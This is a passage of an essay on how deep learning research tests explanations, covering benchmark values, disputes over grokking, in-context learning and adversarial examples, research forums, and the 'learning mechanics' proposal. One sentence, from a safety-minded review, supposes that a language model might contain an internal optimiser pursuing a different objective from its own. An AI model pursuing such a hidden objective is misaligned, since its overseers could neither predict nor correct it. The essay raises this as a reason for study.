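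Dotan and Milli think the size of ImageNet was part of the reason. In 2010 it had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 classes, while its main predecessor had 19,737 images in 20 classes. The win therefore also persuaded people to judge models in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where neural networks do best. Dotan and Milli call this self-reinforcing, and add that the new standard carried social values because it favoured organisations that could afford the hardware and gave less weight to privacy and energy use.

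Dotan and Milli's argument is about types of model, which they say are not theories, so extending it to explanations is an inference. The closest parallel is the comparison of induction heads with function-vector heads, where the result depended on how Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning, so the choice of measure partly determined which explanation won. Unlike in Dotan and Milli's case, Yin and Steinhardt could apply both measures to the same ablations and see exactly where the measures gave different results.

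Researchers' values can also lead them to focus on one explanation before the evidence is in. *A review of in-context learning hypotheses*, written with AI safety in mind, points out that it matters which learning algorithm a language model approximates. If the model contains an optimisation process, that process might pursue a different objective from the model's. This possibility is a good reason to investigate the gradient-descent account closely, but it doesn't make that account more likely to be true.

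### The case for tinkering

Some of the critics accept a role for exploration. Forde and Paganini consider it appropriate early on, when it helps researchers form a hypothesis. After Yann LeCun, a leading deep learning researcher, objected to the alchemy lecture, Rahimi agreed in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "alchemical approaches are important" because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers learn what experienced builders already knew.

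Some historical examples support experimenting without a prior hypothesis. Simon and colleagues note that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped motivate it, as aeroplanes did for aerodynamics. In machine learning, no theory had led researchers to expect adversarial examples or grokking. Researchers might have found them later, or not at all, if they had only tested hypotheses stated in advance.

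Practical success is harder to use as evidence for an explanation. In the 2018 blog post *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman lists mathematical theory, toy problems, benchmarks, success in applications and success in the marketplace among the ways people choose methods. He argues that none is enough alone, so it makes sense to care about all of them. He also quotes the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, who compares getting a method to work on a dataset to a very weak statistical test, because researchers adjust settings by hand and report only their best results.

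Gelman's list is about choosing methods. The speed-up from batch normalisation is a good reason for an engineer to use it, but it isn't evidence that reducing internal covariate shift causes the speed-up. Engineering results can help researchers judge an explanation when the explanation predicts something about them in advance, such as which change to the method would remove the benefit. Santurkar and colleagues got their evidence this way, by reintroducing the shifting inputs.

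### Two forums for testing explanations

In 2015, Yarin Gal was already urging researchers, in *The Science of Deep Learning*, to study their own tools with methods from the natural sciences. But conferences mostly judge papers one at a time and have no regular place for critics and authors to work through an explanation together.

*Distill* briefly provided a place for researchers to debate an explanation in print. On 6 August 2019, it published a discussion of non-robust features, three months after the original paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", appeared. The discussion lists twelve authors, six from the original paper and six commenters. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues thanked the commenters for designing experiments and said the exchange had refined their understanding.

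The argument over the information bottleneck was also public, on OpenReview, but it went badly, so openness alone was evidently not enough. The *Distill* commenters had reproduced the main effect before they criticised its interpretation, whereas the two sides on OpenReview could not agree on the measurement. They were also arguing while a conference was deciding whether to accept one side's paper, which may have made the exchange more heated.

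*Distill* did not last as a regular forum. In July 2021 its volunteer editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. They cited burnout and doubted whether running a journal was better than encouraging authors to self-publish.

A newer attempt is the workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)* at ICLR 2026. It invites controlled experiments that "can validate or falsify existing theories and assumptions", in contrast to theorems about oversimplified settings. Its organisers call this approach largely underexplored and want to bring together researchers scattered across several subfields. The disputes over grokking and in-context learning contain many such experiments, so this scattering may be a bigger problem than a shortage of experiments. The announcement does not include Forde and Paganini's proposal to accept studies before their results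 are known, and a workshop that chooses among finished experiments can still favour those with striking results.

### What a scientific theory would have to do

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a theory of deep learning is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and gradient. The obstacle is complexity. Their evidence for progress includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, simple laws that relate a model's performance to its size, and similar internal representations in networks of different designs. They set seven requirements for the theory:

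- **Fundamental:** it starts from how training works and eventually derives its other assumptions from that.
- **Mathematical:** it makes exact quantitative statements.
- **Predictive:** simple, repeatable measurements confirm its claims.
- **Comprehensive:** it covers training, internal representations and final weights in a single picture.
- **Intuitive:** it makes deep learning easier to understand.
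- **Useful:** it helps people build networks and make them safe.
- **Humble:** it states where it stops working.

Most explanations in the three disputes meet only some of these criteria. Truong and colleagues' law for the grokking delay is mathematical and predictive, and they found several of its limits, including layer normalisation. But it is not yet fundamental, because it is a curve fitted to measurements. The superposition account is more intuitive and includes a formula for interference, but it cannot yet predict how vulnerable a full-size network will be.

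Adversarial examples are an awkward subject for learning mechanics, which favours average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, because attackers deliberately look for the worst case. A theory could still predict an average over images, such as the typical distance to the nearest error, as Gilmer and colleagues' theorem does for spheres.

The main example of practical use is a rule called maximal update parameterisation, or μP. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at full size, which is expensive. μP specifies how to rescale the learning rate and related settings with width so that the best value stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

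Simon and colleagues propose that learning mechanics could check the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and do not expect the first to replace the second. One assumption it could check is that features correspond to directions in a network's internal state, which the superposition account depends on. Another is that identifiable components carry out particular functions, which underlies experiments that remove attention heads to locate a function. A theory that showed when these assumptions fail would affect how much weight those experiments deserve.

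They also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, arguing that successful deep learning is recent and that major sciences took decades to develop. Another objection is that existing theory covers only networks far simpler than language models. They reply that a theory of one part can help before anyone understands the whole, as with μP.

The reviewer at *Quick Paper Review* is unpersuaded and calls the paper closer to a manifesto than a neutral assessment, though clear and valuable. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts people already knew, and that even the rules for scaling settings can come from experiments or a simple toy model. Engineers have told the reviewer that such theories do not help with large language models. The reviewer also objects that a theory of training dynamics would not reveal the algorithm inside any particular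 network, so even a successful theory would fall short of the paper's title.

The objection about known facts is the most serious for choosing between explanations, because several rivals can usually be fitted to a result once it is known. The paper's own standard of prediction answers this objection in principle, and μP's success across network widths is a partial answer. The objection about scope is a fair criticism of the paper's title but less damaging to the research programme, since Simon and colleagues say plainly that they do not aim to describe everything.

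A more sympathetic forum post, *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, is by a researcher in the area who admits that the paper flatters their own work. The researcher has yet to find a satisfying theory of data, meaning an account of what makes real images and text learnable. Simon and colleagues list such a theory among their open problems, along with a formal definition of a feature. Both gaps affect explanations of adversarial examples. Off-manifold accounts need a description of where natural images lie, and the features account still needs a definition that excludes the artificial features Nakkiran and Goh constructed.
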